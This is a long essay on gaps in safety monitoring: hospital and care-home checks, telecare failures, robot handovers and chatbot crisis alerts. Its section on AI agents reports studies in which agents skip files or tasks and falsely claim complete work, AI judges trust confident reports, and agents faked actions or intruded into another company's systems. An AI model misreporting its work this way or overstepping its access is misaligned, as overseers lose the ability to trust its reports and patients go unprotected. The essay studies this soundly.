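Hayes (2023), in *Morgan-Rose Hart*, reports that a member of staff checked on Hart in person at 14:06 on 6 July. Staff missed the next hourly check, and CCTV later showed that several entries for the rest of the afternoon could not be correct. At 15:31 somebody reset an Oxevision alert that required an in-person visit, but nobody visited. Staff then tried several times to read her vital signs on the screen, but the system could not get a reading. Nobody went to her until 16:20, when staff found her unresponsive.

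Several people therefore had a sign that something might be wrong. Each may have assumed that a colleague was dealing with it, although the coroner's report doesn't establish what they thought. Resetting an alert makes that assumption more likely, because it clears the warning for the whole team when only one person has decided what to do. The trust never found out who reset the alert, partly because it had no accurate record of who held which security pass.

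The trust has since changed the system so that after a reset, an alert's timer keeps running and the alert sounds again at intervals. This is an improvement because a single mistaken reset no longer silences the alert for good. Keeping each alert open until a named person has accepted it and gone to the room would be safer still.

Northgate had a similar problem without any technology. On the night Harris died, the ward had no nurse in charge, and staff were told to "muck in" rather than given specific tasks. This kind of arrangement leaves no particular person responsible for a missed check, though it can feel cooperative.

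Some gaps in supervision are also easy to predict. Hayes describes chaotic mealtimes on Elise's ward, when patients moved between areas without the supervision they were supposed to have. Because meals happen at the same times every day, patients could learn when staff were stretched, and managers could have scheduled extra staff for those times.

### Reductions that doctors ordered

The American malpractice cases show what changes when someone openly decides to reduce checks, though the best-known example may have been a misunderstanding. Grant's *Malpractice Verdicts*, a 2007 column for psychiatrists, describes a woman in Hawaii whose psychiatrist ordered checks every 15 minutes. Her family claimed that a nurse thought the order covered only the first 24 hours and so stopped the checks. The woman then died by suicide. The psychiatrist, who said he had not known that the checks had stopped,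 won the case, and the hospital settled.

According to the family, the nurse thought the reduction in checks was authorised, while the psychiatrist thought the checks had not been reduced. An order stating when the checks would end, or that only a doctor could end them, would probably have prevented the confusion. It may not have saved her, though, because both the psychiatrist and the nursing staff had seen her shortly before she was found.

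The column's second case did involve a clinical decision. A New York psychiatrist reduced a police lieutenant's checks from every 15 minutes to every 30, and the lieutenant died by suicide the next day. The psychiatrist argued that tighter restrictions would have felt like imprisonment to a police officer. A court awarded the family $71,989 and assigned 65% of the fault to the hospital and 35% to the psychiatrist.

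In *Topel v. Long Island Jewish Med. Ctr* (1981), the New York Court of Appeals reached the opposite result on similar facts. Harold Topel, a detective with severe depression, was under constant observation in March 1972 when this was reduced to a check every 15 minutes. He died by suicide two days later. His doctor had noted that constant watching made Topel more agitated and feared that it might worsen his heart condition. The doctor also hoped that a more relaxed ward would help Topel recover and make him more willing to accept treatment. The court held that weighing these reasons against the danger was a matter of professional judgement.

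Judge Fuchsberg dissented on the doctor's liability. He pointed out that Topel's danger had been rising when the observation was reduced, and that an expert had testified the decision fell outside accepted practice. A jury had agreed with the expert before the trial judge dismissed the case. Fuchsberg thought the majority had come close to protecting any medical judgement, however bad.

Fuchsberg's objection is convincing, because a doctor can have reasons that aren't good enough. But the nurses knew about the change and could have objected to it, and nine years later judges could weigh the doctor's reasons. Nobody could have objected to the skipped checks on Elise, because her chart recorded them as done.

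### Why people skip checks and ignore alarms

Workload is the most obvious reason. Brian O'Donnell, the manager of Elise's ward, had "constantly" raised staffing with senior managers, according to the BBC's *'We were short-staffed', NHS boss tells inquest*. He told the Lampard Inquiry that he was told no more staff were available and he should get on with it. Another manager, Zoe Bunting, thought staffing had influenced the observation levels set for patients. If she is right, some patients were put on a lower level because the ward was short-staffed, with nothing in the notes to distinguish them from patients who had improved.

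Checks can also come to seem pointless. In the invented care home, a harmful event happens on one resident-night in 1,000. An assistant who visits twenty residents every hour through an eight-hour night makes 160 visits, and an event happens about once every 50 nights, or once every 8,000 visits. Someone who skips a few visits a night could go for years without seeing any harm from it, and would reasonably but wrongly conclude that the visits do nothing.

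A tired assistant who has missed a check can leave the chart blank and face questions in the morning, or write "asleep" and almost certainly face none. Punishing false entries more harshly may help a little, but it also gives staff more reason to hide them. The Essex trust says it now encourages staff to admit missed checks so that somebody can act on them. That is the right aim, but staff will believe the trust only if it doesn't punish them for admitting checks they missed because of an impossible workload.

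Alarms lose their effect in a similar way. Drew and colleagues (2014) recorded every alarm in five intensive care units in San Francisco for a month and counted 187 audible alarms per bed per day. Of the more than 12,000 heart rhythm alarms they reviewed, 89% were false. Bonafide and colleagues (2017) filmed nurses at a children's hospital in Philadelphia, where about one alarm in 200 needed action. The nurses typically took about ten minutes to respond, and longer as their shifts went on.

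People ignore alarms partly because so many are false, not just out of laziness. In a laboratory experiment by Bliss, Gilson and Deaton (1995), most people answered alarms about as often as the alarms were true. A nurse who did the same with the prediction program described earlier, where under 2% of alarms came before a real event, would ignore nearly all of them. Staff in Essex ignoring the constant alerts Dawn Low heard fits this pattern. Telling staff to keep the sound on, as the trust did, helps only if the alerts are accurate enough to be worth answering.

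### Do AI agents skip checks?

No published trials have tested whether AI caretakers skip checks on real patients. The closest evidence comes from AI agents, programs built on language models that carry out long tasks by themselves, mostly in software development. These agents skip work, and they often report the skipped work as done.

In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) asked twelve models to review sets of files, such as the code of a billing service or a collection of mathematical proofs. Every set was small enough for the model to read in full. The researchers put no pressure on the agents to lie and asked them to report how they had done the review. They compared each report with the log of what the agent had opened. The test was lenient, because they counted a file as opened if the agent had seen a single distinctive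 line from it.

The agent left at least one file unopened in 67.9% of 1,140 runs. The table shows how often this happened for some of the models and what the agents then reported.

| Model | Runs with unopened files | Admitted it | Didn't mention it | Claimed a full review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 61% | 41% | 0% | 59% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 53% | 25% | 2% | 74% |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 59% | 5% | 37% | 58% |
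| Grok-4.6 | 82% | 24% | 66% | 10% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 100% | 15% | 30% | 55% |
| All twelve models | 68% | 20% | 28% | 53% |

The last three columns are shares of the runs with unopened files. Gemini attempted only two of the five kinds of task.

Agents that had read less than a tenth of the material claimed a full review about as often as those that had read nearly all of it, so the claim didn't show how much an agent had read. Agents that falsely claimed a full review missed 58% of the defects the researchers had planted in the files, while agents that had opened every file missed 32%.

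We can't infer from these rates how often a care program would skip a room. Smyth and colleagues used only five scenarios and deliberately made them demanding, because simpler ones did not reliably produce the behaviour. Checking twenty rooms is also shorter and more regular than reviewing a large body of code. But users got no warning in four out of five incomplete reviews, which is worrying for care because a nurse can cover for a program that reports the rooms it missed.

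*From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) finds similar false reports on tasks involving everyday apps. Among agents that explicitly state when they have finished, 75.8% of failures came with a claim of success. Agents made more of these false claims on easier tasks, because they declared success after very little work. That is a bad sign for routine checks, which are easy and nearly always find nothing.

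Sometimes an agent does real work but leaves out the part that matters, then reports that it has finished. In *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026), 69.3% of the false claims in agents' reports overstated what the agent had achieved. One agent passed 225 tests and reported that it was done, but it had put the finished work in the wrong place and so hadn't met the user's request. A care program could similarly report that it had raised the alarm when it had sent a message that nobody received.

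Watching and waiting is a different skill from reviewing files. *SentinelBench* (Maldaner, Fourney and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on it directly, with 100 tasks on simulated websites, such as watching a share price and telling the user when it reached a certain level. In 20 of the tasks the event never came, and an agent passed only if it was still watching at the end. Across three models and two ways of waiting, agents completed between 46% and 75% of tasks that lasted up to ten minutes. The failures include false alarms and mistakes in using the websites as well as missed events.

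When the researchers stretched the tasks to 40 minutes, GPT-5.4 completed 56% of them by pausing for a period it chose and then looking again, but 69%, at about a tenth of the cost, when a simpler tool watched the page and woke it after something relevant changed. A care home could use the same design, with a basic sensor program running all night and a language model responding to what it detects. The home would then depend on the sensor program's rule for when to wake the model, and if that rule were badly chosen, the model would not wake when needed.

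### Why agents and people fail alike

Fatigue can't explain these results, because software doesn't get tired. Smyth and colleagues suggest that training is to blame. Developers reward a model when its work appears to be complete, and an evaluator who can't see what the model did may rate a confident summary above an honest admission that the work is unfinished. When the work is long and tedious, claiming to have finished takes much less effort than finishing. They did not test this explanation, but it would put the model in much the same position as the assistant who is questioned about a blank but not about a false entry.

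Rewarding honesty may help, but it has not stopped AI models from giving misleading reports. OpenAI traced false claims by its earlier o3 model to the way it was rewarded, and trained the model to admit when it had failed. Its later GPT-5.6 models still gave misleading reports in 93.6% of the runs where they had left files unopened.

Adding more agents doesn't reliably help either. When Smyth and colleagues required agents to delegate parts of the review to other agents, more reviews covered every file. But 83% to 100% of the reviews that were still incomplete, depending on the model, gave no warning. Having a second model read the reports is also a weak safeguard, because *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* finds that AI judges treat confident wording as evidence of success. The second watcher then relies on the first, as happened on the ward in Harlow.

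One advantage of agents over people is that the software around them can log every action. Such a log shows whether the program sampled the sensor in room 15 at 3:40, while a nurse's chart shows only what the nurse wrote. The agent must not be able to change the log. Smyth and colleagues cite an incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face. The research group METR found clear evidence of faked actions in at least 96 of about 1,300 transcripts. Someone also has to read the log. In Elise's case, accurate camera timings existed from the first day, but the trust's investigators didn't use them.

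### One policy in thousands of rooms

Even if an AI caretaker skipped no more checks than people do, it could be more dangerous if it kept skipping the same residents. Suppose that assistants in many care homes each skip 5% of hourly visits at random. The chance that a particular resident misses three given visits in a row is 5% × 5% × 5%, or one in 8,000. If a program also skips 5% of checks, but always for the same 5% of residents because its model wrongly treats something about them as a sign of safety, one resident in 20 gets no checks at all.

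People don't skip checks at random either. On Epstein's last night, staff missed every round for nearly eight hours. But that failure was confined to one unit, and staff in another jail would not have stopped their rounds at the same moment. If 1,000 care homes with twenty residents each use the same program, the flaw leaves 1,000 of their 20,000 residents without checks on the same night. An update that lengthened the interval between checks after ten quiet nights could affect even more residents within hours.

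The same uniformity makes software easier to repair. A company that finds a flaw can correct it in every home by the next evening, whereas Ali's trust was still reporting more falsified records a year into its efforts to change how staff worked. But the company has to find the flaw first, and if every home uses the same program, no home's results will stand out. To find flaws, it could try changes in a few homes before the rest, and keep some visits by people that don't depend on the program's decisions. An assistant who looks into room 15 at four in the morning, whatever the screen shows, might find a problem that the program is also missing in many other rooms.

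## What should happen when the system reaches its own limits?

Batteries run down, networks fail, and cameras lose sight of people. These failures don't reduce a resident's need for monitoring, so someone else has to take over until the system works again. An assistant who looks into room 15 regardless of what the screen shows is also useful when the program can't monitor the room.

### Where monitoring systems stop working

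About 2 million people in the UK use telecare, usually a pendant or button that connects them to a staffed call centre, according to a plan by two government departments, DHSC and DSIT's *Telecare National Action Plan* (2025). Some newer alarms reach the centre through the home's broadband router, and a power cut can break that route in several places. TSA's *Digital Social Alarm Protocol Guidance*, from the industry's advisory body, gives the backup power at each point:

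| Part of the route | Backup power |
|---|---|
| Alarm unit | At least 24 hours |
| Home broadband router | None as standard, or up to an hour for some vulnerable customers |
| Street cabinet, where fibre doesn't reach the home | 4 hours |
| Telephone exchange | 7 days |

In a power cut, the alarm unit may stay on all day but be unable to reach anybody. The person may also be more likely to fall because the lights are out. A SIM card can give the alarm a second route, and TSA considers two routes safer than one.

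Losing the network can also make a robot worse at interpreting its sensor data. *Privacy at Home* (Schulz, Herstad and Holone, 2018) notes that many social robots send this data to other computers because their size and batteries limit the computing power they can carry. If the Wi-Fi drops, such a robot might keep moving around the flat but be unable to recognise a fall. Shared computers can also run short of computing power, as happened at 3:40 in the invented care home, when the program sampled room 15 less often.

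Sensors also have a limited view. The radar in Wuxi was by the bed, so when the woman slipped in the living room, it could detect only that nobody was nearby. A robot's laser scanner typically works at one fixed height and could miss somebody lying below that height. Some radio sensors can detect breathing through a wall, as Schulz and colleagues point out, but many people would object to that more than to a camera they can see.

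A faulty update can stop many devices at once. On 19 July 2024, one from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, by Microsoft's estimate, and disrupted GP surgeries across England. Other changes happen slowly enough to plan for. British mobile operators intend to close their 2G and 3G networks by the end of 2033, and any alarm that depends on them will need replacing.

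A sensor can give a poor measurement even when it has power, a network connection and a clear view. For example, Oxevision's readings of pulse and breathing depend on the patient keeping still. The statisticians Donnelly and Christodoulou told the Lampard Inquiry that the studies behind such readings covered only a certain range of skin tones, and that tattoos could interfere. Sjoding and colleagues (2020) found that clip-on oxygen sensors missed low oxygen nearly three times as often in Black patients as in white patients. A hospital that relied on either device without checking how well it worked for different patients would protect some of them less than others, and the device's average accuracy would not show the difference.

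### Writing the limits down

Safety engineers start by stating the conditions in which a system should work. Developers of self-driving cars call these the operational design domain, which includes the types of road, speeds and weather the car can handle. A maker of care technology could do the same. The scheme in Guangzhou that monitors water and electricity use, for example, can detect a change in someone's routine, but Chen Xu of Wuhan University told 林 and 乐 that such data may reveal a heart attack or stroke too late. The scheme's stated conditions should therefore exclude sudden emergencies, so that nobody gives up an alarm pendant and relies on the meter instead.

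The system then has to detect when it is outside those conditions. Software can often detect movement or a covered lens, and it should then show "no reading" instead of the last good number. Staff also need a rule that they go to the room when they see "no reading". Nobody went to Morgan-Rose Hart's room in time. Software may not detect that a tattoo or an untested skin tone has made a reading unreliable. For patients with either, a nurse should compare the camera's reading with a manual measurement when they arrive, and not use the camera for pulse or breathing if the two disagree.

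Once a system is outside its limits, it needs a fallback that keeps people safe. Under a UN regulation from 2020, a car that steers itself along a motorway has to keep driving while it warns the driver to take over. If the driver doesn't respond, the car brings itself to a stop, normally no sooner than ten seconds after the warning.

Only the first part of this rule works for a care robot. Stopping usually makes a car less dangerous, but a resident is no safer when a robot stops monitoring. The only adequate fallback is to bring in a person, or another system that can reliably call one.

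### Why silence must count as a fault

Railway engineers faced a similar problem in the 1870s. The inventor William Robinson built a signal that turned to danger when a train completed an electric circuit through the rails. If a wire broke or the battery died, the signal stayed clear even with a train on the line. Robinson then reversed the design, so that a constant current kept the signal clear and anything that interrupted the current, whether a train or a fault, turned it to danger.

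A fall sensor that sends a message only when somebody falls has the same flaw as Robinson's first design. It sends nothing when the resident is safe or when its battery is flat, so the staff can't tell the difference and will probably assume the resident is fine. The project board at the Essex trust made a similar mistake when it received no reports of Wi-Fi failures on Elise Sebastian's ward and didn't ask why.

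A caretaker robot can send a heartbeat, a regular signal that it is working. A separate timer counts down from, say, three minutes, and each heartbeat resets it. If the timer reaches zero, it raises an alarm. The timer needs its own power supply and should run on a different machine, because a timer inside the robot would fail with it.

The countdown to an alarm should be long enough to allow for a few missed heartbeats. Suppose each device sends a heartbeat every minute and the network loses 1% of them at random. If one missed heartbeat raised an alarm, a home with twenty devices would get 288 false alarms a day. If it took three in a row, the home would get about one false alarm every five weeks, and staff would learn of a real fault only two minutes later. Wireless networks tend to lose signals in bursts, so there would be more false alarms than this, but the longer countdown would still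 clearly be worthwhile.

A heartbeat also has to show that the device is doing its job. If a robot sends one whenever its computer is on, a frozen camera will go unnoticed. The program should send a heartbeat only after it has taken a fresh reading and processed it. Even then, the signal may not reach the people who would respond. TSA explains that a telecare alarm's heartbeat goes to the web portal that manages the devices, and can't show whether the link to the call centre works. Checking that link requires a test call to the centre.

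Analogue alarms traditionally made a test call every 28 days, so a fault that occurred at a random time would go unnoticed for two weeks on average. TSA recommends a daily test for digital alarms, which cuts the average to 12 hours, plus any wait before someone reads the centre's daily report of missed tests. The daily test sends only data, so the service still has to test the voice connection with the user every month.

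Some systems can reveal a dead sensor without a heartbeat signal because they send an alert when they record no activity. If a Hefei door sensor's battery died, the system would presumably record no movement and send its usual alert after 24 hours, and the visitor would find the fault. According to Xinhua, the homes also have smoke detectors, but a dead one would trigger no such alert unless it had its own heartbeat signal.

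### What went wrong with Britain's telecare alarms

Britain's move from analogue to digital phone lines, due to finish on 31 January 2027, has shown the danger of lacking these protections. DHSC and DSIT report serious incidents, including a small number of deaths, in which telecare devices failed to work properly after the switch. In some incidents nobody had correctly identified the customer as a telecare user, and in others the connection had technical problems. Analogue alarms also fail more often on digital lines.

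The communications regulator Ofcom (2025) fined Virgin Media £23.8 million for failures between August 2022 and December 2023. The company had not properly recorded which customers had telecare. It also disconnected telecare customers who didn't respond to its attempts to move them, despite knowing the risks. While disconnected, thousands of people had alarms that couldn't reach a monitoring centre. The BBC's *Virgin Media fined £24m for leaving vulnerable customers 'at risk of harm'* adds that neither the regulator nor the company gave an exact number or said how long people were at risk, so we can't estimate how many emergencies went unanswered.

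Virgin Media had treated its customers' silence as a failure to cooperate. But someone who doesn't answer letters about a phone line may have dementia, be in hospital, or not understand the letters, and these are all reasons to send somebody to the house. The company has since contacted 42,991 telecare customers to help them switch over, and it now keeps trying to reach those who don't respond instead of disconnecting them.

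The person at home may also have to notice the fault. Camden Council tells its staff that an alarm unit with no phone connection sounds a regular tone and flashes a light, but can't alert the call centre. The resident has to do that, perhaps after her usual phone has stopped working. A resident who is deaf or confused might not report the fault.

The government now expects phone companies not to move telecare users until the company, the customer or the telecare provider has confirmed that they have a working alarm. This rule is sensible, but it depends on identifying the telecare users first. In February 2026, Ofcom raised concerns that BT's staff could misjudge whether a customer had telecare, and that BT could be slow or inconsistent in restoring service when an alarm stopped working after the move. *Ofcom secure BT changes to protect vulnerable UK users during digital phone* (Jackson,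 2026) reports that BT has since added system alerts, staff training and stronger checks after the move.

The confirmation should also come from a real test, in which the user presses the pendant and somebody at the centre answers. Ofcom (2026) similarly says that a simulation can show that a network can start an emergency call, but only an end-to-end test shows that the call reaches the right centre with the right location. Not all network providers run these tests regularly.

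Phone companies can't wait for replies forever, because the old network is failing. Under the *Communication Providers Final Engagement Protocol* (2026), they will end service for customers who repeatedly don't respond, after following safeguards. In early November, about a million lines had still not moved off the old network, according to Euronews' *One million UK customers at risk as end of analogue phone line looms* (2026). Most of these customers may not have telecare, but the companies' poor records make it hard to be sure.

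### Handing over before the battery runs out

Moving a telecare user to a new line is a kind of handover, and a robot that needs to charge has to arrange one every night. Suppose Arthur, who is 86 and unsteady, lives in the invented care home and has a robot in his room. He gets up at three unpredictable times in an eight-hour night and falls on one in 200 of these occasions. The robot reminds him to use his walking frame and calls an assistant. Like the robot in Schulz and colleagues' example, it isn't strong enough to lift him.

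The robot needs to charge for 40 minutes, a twelfth of the night. If it goes to a dock in the corridor, Arthur will get up during about one charge in five. He will fall during a charge about once every 800 nights, and will then lie on the floor for an average of 20 minutes before the robot comes back. If a thousand residents like him had the same robot, more than one would fall during a charge each night, on average.

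A safe handover might go like this, on a night when the robot must start charging by 3:00:

| Time | What happens | Who is responsible for watching |
|---|---|---|
| 2:10 | The robot sends a warning to Anita, the assistant on Arthur's corridor. It says when the robot must charge, for how long, and that Arthur last got up at 1:30. | The robot |
| 2:15 | Anita is helping someone else and hasn't replied. The robot sends the request to Paul, the other assistant. | The robot |
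| 2:17 | Paul accepts, goes to the room and checks that Arthur's bed sensor rings his handset. | The robot |
| 2:20 | Paul confirms that the sensor works. The robot goes to its dock. | Paul |
| 3:00 | The robot returns, detects Arthur in bed and breathing, and reports that it is ready. | Paul |
| 3:02 | Paul confirms, and the robot resumes. | The robot |

The warning comes 50 minutes before the deadline so an assistant can say no. If it came when the battery was nearly flat, the assistant would have no real choice. The request also goes to one named person at a time. If it went to "the night team", Anita and Paul might each assume the other had answered, as may have happened among the staff on Hart's ward.

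A handset lying in a coat pocket might show that a message has arrived, so the system needs a separate sign that somebody has accepted responsibility. Starmer and colleagues (2014) studied a programme at nine children's hospitals that trained junior doctors to hand over patients in a standard way, ending with the receiver repeating the main points. Medical errors fell by 23% after the hospitals introduced it. The study had no comparison hospitals, and the programme made other changes too, but repeating the plan is an easy way to check whether somebody has understood it, and Paul's test of the bed sensor serves the same purpose.

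If neither assistant accepts, the robot should contact the nurse in charge and keep watching. It should also keep some battery in reserve, so that at 3:00 it can sound an alarm at the nurses' station and stay with Arthur until somebody comes. Leaving to charge before someone accepts would create a self-chosen gap in monitoring, even if the robot has a good reason to charge.

The software should record each step, including the request Anita didn't answer. If she misses most requests at that hour, the manager can move the robot's charging to a quieter time. A timer at the nurses' station should sound at 3:05 if the robot hasn't resumed monitoring, because Paul might otherwise assume it had and turn to another job. If the robot returns to an empty bed, it should raise an alarm.

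Most of this would be unnecessary if the dock were in Arthur's room with a clear view of the bed. The robot could then watch him while it charged, and would lose only its ability to move. The home could also charge it during the day while staff are with Arthur, if the battery lasts all night. Splitting the charge into four ten-minute sessions would cut the longest Arthur could wait on the floor to ten minutes if nobody else was watching. But it would need four handovers, each a chance for a mistake.

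### Nineteen minutes in Wuxi

Someone who lives alone has nobody down the corridor to help, so a fallback at home depends on how quickly people can get there. In the Wuxi case, 19 minutes passed between the radar's alert at 1:10 a.m. and the call for an ambulance. The call-centre worker spent five minutes trying to reach the woman, and her family took another 11 to report finding her. Confirming the details and calling the ambulance took the last three.

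A faster sensor would have made almost no difference, because the worker had responded within three seconds. Calling the woman and her family at the same time might have saved up to five minutes, but it would also wake the family whenever she went to the kitchen and didn't pick up the phone. Calling an ambulance at 1:15 would have saved 14 minutes, but doing so routinely would send many ambulances to other people who were fine. The woman had only scrapes, so she could safely wait. If she had been unable to breathe, even the fastest version of this response would probably have been too slow.

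The outcome also depended on relatives who answered the phone at night and could get there quickly. Hefei's scheme is safer in this respect, because community workers and officials provide a second and third level of response. The Wuxi worker rang the family again the next day and learned that the woman was stable. A follow-up call is also a good time to ask whether the bedside sensor is enough for someone who fell in another room.

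The same chain could respond to a fault, but the worker would have less information. A silent radar might mean a loose plug or a power cut. Ringing an elderly woman at 1 a.m. over every network failure would soon make her unplug the device. A second sensor on a separate connection, such as a door sensor with its own SIM card, would let the worker find out more before waking anyone. If the second sensor was silent too, the worker should ring her and then send somebody.

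### Does the fallback cost as much as the staff?

If each robot needs its own human standby who must always be ready to take over, the care home might as well pay that person to do the watching. This argument is less convincing when many residents can share one standby.

The invented care home has twenty residents, and hourly visits of three minutes each take 60 minutes of staff time an hour, or one assistant's whole night. If sensors allow the home to visit every three hours instead, that frees about 320 minutes over an eight-hour night. If five of the most unsteady residents have robots like Arthur's, and an assistant has to stand in the room during every charge, the cover takes 200 minutes. The home still saves two hours, but with eight robots it would save nothing. If the assistant can rely on a bed sensor and do other work nearby, the cover takes much less staff time.

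A call centre also needs few staff to cover unplanned faults if the faults happen independently. Suppose it monitors 1,000 homes and each home's device is out of action 1% of the time. On average, ten devices will be down at once, and more than 20 will be down less than 0.2% of the time, so the centre needs only enough staff to handle about 20 homes.

That calculation fails when one cause stops many devices at once. A power cut across a town or a bad update could leave all 1,000 homes unmonitored, and no affordable team could visit them all within an hour. Providers have to make such failures rarer and smaller by giving routers longer-lasting batteries and updating a few homes at a time. They also need a list of who to visit first. DHSC's *Digital telecare commissioning guidelines* (2026), published in October for organisations that buy telecare services, include requirements on resilience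 and on access to performance data. A council could use that data to find out how often its alarms fail together before deciding how many people to keep on call.

The objection is strongest when a provider has already spent the savings. In one economic model of Oxevision, using fewer agency staff was an example of a saving that would leave safe staffing levels unchanged. Donnelly told the Lampard Inquiry that a ward with no agency staff might struggle to achieve the full saving. Such a ward could still cut its regular night staff, but they would have to respond when the camera failed.

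How much a fallback costs depends mostly on the critical window. If a resident can safely wait an hour, one responder in a car can cover a whole district. If help has to arrive within five minutes, somebody must already be in the building, and the home must pay for that person however good the robot is.

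## What should a chatbot do when a user it supports may be in danger?

When a sensor fails in a care home, an assistant can check on the resident in person, but a chatbot company often doesn't know where a user is and has nobody nearby to send. The chatbot also relies on the conversation alone to monitor the user, so monitoring stops when the user stops typing.

### From a worrying message to an alert

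OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, has published the most detail about its system. Classifiers, programs that sort text into categories, scan conversations for signs of danger. OpenAI also trains the chatbot to recognise distress, refuse dangerous requests and suggest a helpline, such as 988 in the United States or Samaritans in the UK. If a reply still breaks the safety rules, a classifier can block it. In September 2025 OpenAI began sending some conversations that showed acute distress to its "reasoning" models, which it said applied safety guidelines more consistently (Axios, *OpenAI to safeguard ChatGPT for teens and people in crisis*, 2025).

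These steps don't involve anyone the user knows. OpenAI alerts such a person only if an adult user has set up Trusted Contact, an optional feature introduced in May 2026, or if a parent has linked their account to their teenager's. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) describes how human reviewers check for signs of acute distress before the company notifies a parent, who can't read the conversation.

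An alert of this kind is not a full handover, because the trusted contact agrees to the role in advance but doesn't have to confirm that they have read a particular message or can act on it. OpenAI's *Trusted contacts in ChatGPT* tells contacts that they are not responsible for keeping the user safe, and warns users not to rely on the feature alone. Not holding contacts responsible is fair to a friend who may be asleep or at work. But each account can have only one contact, so if that friend doesn't see the message, there is no one else to alert next, as there would be in Hefei.

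In December 2025, Anthropic said that a classifier scans consumer chats with its chatbot, Claude, for signs of suicide risk and displays a banner with helplines when it detects them. Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, also says Claude should always refer people to emergency services or give basic safety information when a life is at risk. Businesses that build products on Claude can't override this instruction.

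### How many users show signs of crisis

The latest published figures come from OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), which gave the share of users who showed each sign in a given week. ChatGPT had more than a billion weekly users by September 2026, so the last column applies the same rates to a billion people.

| Sign | Share of weekly users | Share of messages | People per billion users |
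|---|---|---|---|
| Possible suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 0.05% | 1.5 million |
| Possible psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% | 700,000 |
| Possible heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% | 1.5 million |

Some people appear in more than one row. In the first row, the user figure counts only people with explicit signs of planning or intent, while the message figure also includes implicit signs of suicidal thoughts. OpenAI warned that its estimates could change significantly as its methods improved, and the mix of users has probably changed since 2025.

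These low rates make human review difficult because most flags would be false, as most of the care home program's alarms were. Suppose a classifier flags 90% of the people in the first row and 1% of everyone else. Among a billion users, it would flag about 11.3 million people a week, and only 12% of them would be at risk. If each review took five minutes, the company would need roughly 24,000 full-time reviewers.

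OpenAI manages with a small review team partly because few users trigger an alert. It may also set a high threshold for sending cases to reviewers, which would save work but miss more people in danger. The company acknowledges this trade-off but hasn't published how many people in danger its alerts miss.

### Gaps that protect privacy

Some monitoring gaps exist because users want them. ChatGPT's temporary chats stay out of the user's history and the chatbot's memory, although OpenAI may keep a copy for up to 30 days for safety reasons. A user can therefore talk about a bad night without the subject coming up again next week. But in a later conversation, the chatbot may lack access to a warning sign that would have changed how it responded.

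OpenAI also treats danger to the user differently from danger to others. It may report an imminent threat against somebody else to the police, but it said in *Helping people when they need it most* (2025) that it was not referring self-harm cases to them, because conversations with ChatGPT are uniquely private. Its April 2026 account of police referrals likewise covers only harm to others.

The reason for this restraint is that people may stop confiding in a chatbot that reports them. NPR's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (2026) describes Sophie Rottenberg, a 29-year-old who told the chatbot about her suicidal thoughts in 2024 but not her therapist, parents or best friend. She died by suicide. An alert might have brought her family to her in time, but if she had known the chatbot could send one, she might not have told it either.

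No published study appears to have measured how many people chatbot alerts deter. The nearest good evidence is from medicine. Ford and colleagues (1997) played recordings of a doctor's appointment to 562 American teenagers and randomly varied what the doctor promised about confidentiality. When the doctor promised confidentiality, 67% said they would go back, compared with 53% when the doctor made no promise. Among those who heard a promise, 62% said they would go back if it had exceptions, as doctors' promises normally must, compared with 72% if it had none. The visit was imaginary, but the results suggest that some teenagers, though not necessarily most, would stay away.

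Compulsory alerts that work well help more people overall unless they deter a very large share of people from confiding. Suppose 100 people in danger would confide in a fully private chatbot, and its advice would lead ten of them to get help. With compulsory alerts, 30% of those who still confide get help. The alerts help more people unless over two-thirds of the 100 stop confiding. If the alerts raised the rate only from 10% to 12%, the benefit would disappear if a sixth of the people stopped confiding. A company that makes alerts compulsory therefore needs to know that they work, as well as how many people they deter.

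A voluntary alert avoids most of this problem for adults, because anyone who declines it can still talk to the chatbot. But people have to set it up before they need it, and NPR reports that someone in a crisis may find it hard to do so. The contact also has a week to accept the invitation, and the feature isn't available in employer or university accounts. OpenAI could ask every adult whether they want the alert when they open an account, for the same reason that Ruth's nurses should ask her at ten in the morning about the night.

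When ChatGPT warns a user that it may alert the contact, it also encourages the user to get in touch with that person themselves. This gives the user a chance to act first and makes the alert less of a betrayal. But the warning may frighten some users into closing the chat, so OpenAI should publish how often that happens.

### Long conversations and missing context

Other gaps are technical. OpenAI admitted in August 2025 that its safeguards were less reliable in long conversations. ChatGPT might correctly suggest a helpline when someone first mentioned suicide, but after many messages it might give an answer that broke its rules.

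This failure is especially serious because the people who talk longest may have nobody else to talk to. Most users never talk that long. Teenagers use ChatGPT for under 15 minutes a day on average, and fewer than 2% use it for more than three hours at a stretch, according to Geo News' *OpenAI says teens use ChatGPT for under 15 minutes a day* (2026). But an average across all teenagers is not reassuring about the few who are lonely or distressed.

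Anthropic's tests from December 2025 showed a similar drop. Its model Claude Opus 4.5 responded appropriately to 98.6% of single messages that showed a clear risk, but in only 86% of longer test conversations. The longer tests were also meant to be harder, so length may not explain the whole difference. The older Opus 4.1 scored 56% on the longer tests, which suggests that developers can reduce the problem considerably.

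A person may also reveal the danger across several conversations, none of which looks alarming alone. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes a partial remedy called safety summaries. A separate model writes short factual notes about earlier signs of danger, and ChatGPT uses them only when a serious concern arises. OpenAI keeps the notes for a limited time.

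In OpenAI's tests, safe responses to users at risk of suicide or self-harm improved by 50% in long conversations and by 39% across separate ones. The company didn't publish the starting rates, so we can't tell how often the chatbot still fails. An improvement of 50% could mean a rise from 20% to 30% or from 60% to 90%. The summaries scored 4.34 out of 5 for accuracy, which is good but leaves some mistakes, and users can't correct a summary they can't see.

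A chatbot has no information about what happens after a user leaves, even if it stores every past conversation. Someone who stops replying may have gone to bed, may have called a friend, or may be in immediate danger. In Hefei, a long silence picked up by the sensors can prompt a visit, but nearly every chatbot conversation ends in silence, so the same rule would produce an alert for almost every user. Chatbot conversations about suicide have no follow-up like the 72-hour contact after psychiatric discharge, though a message the next day would be easy to test with users who agreed to it.

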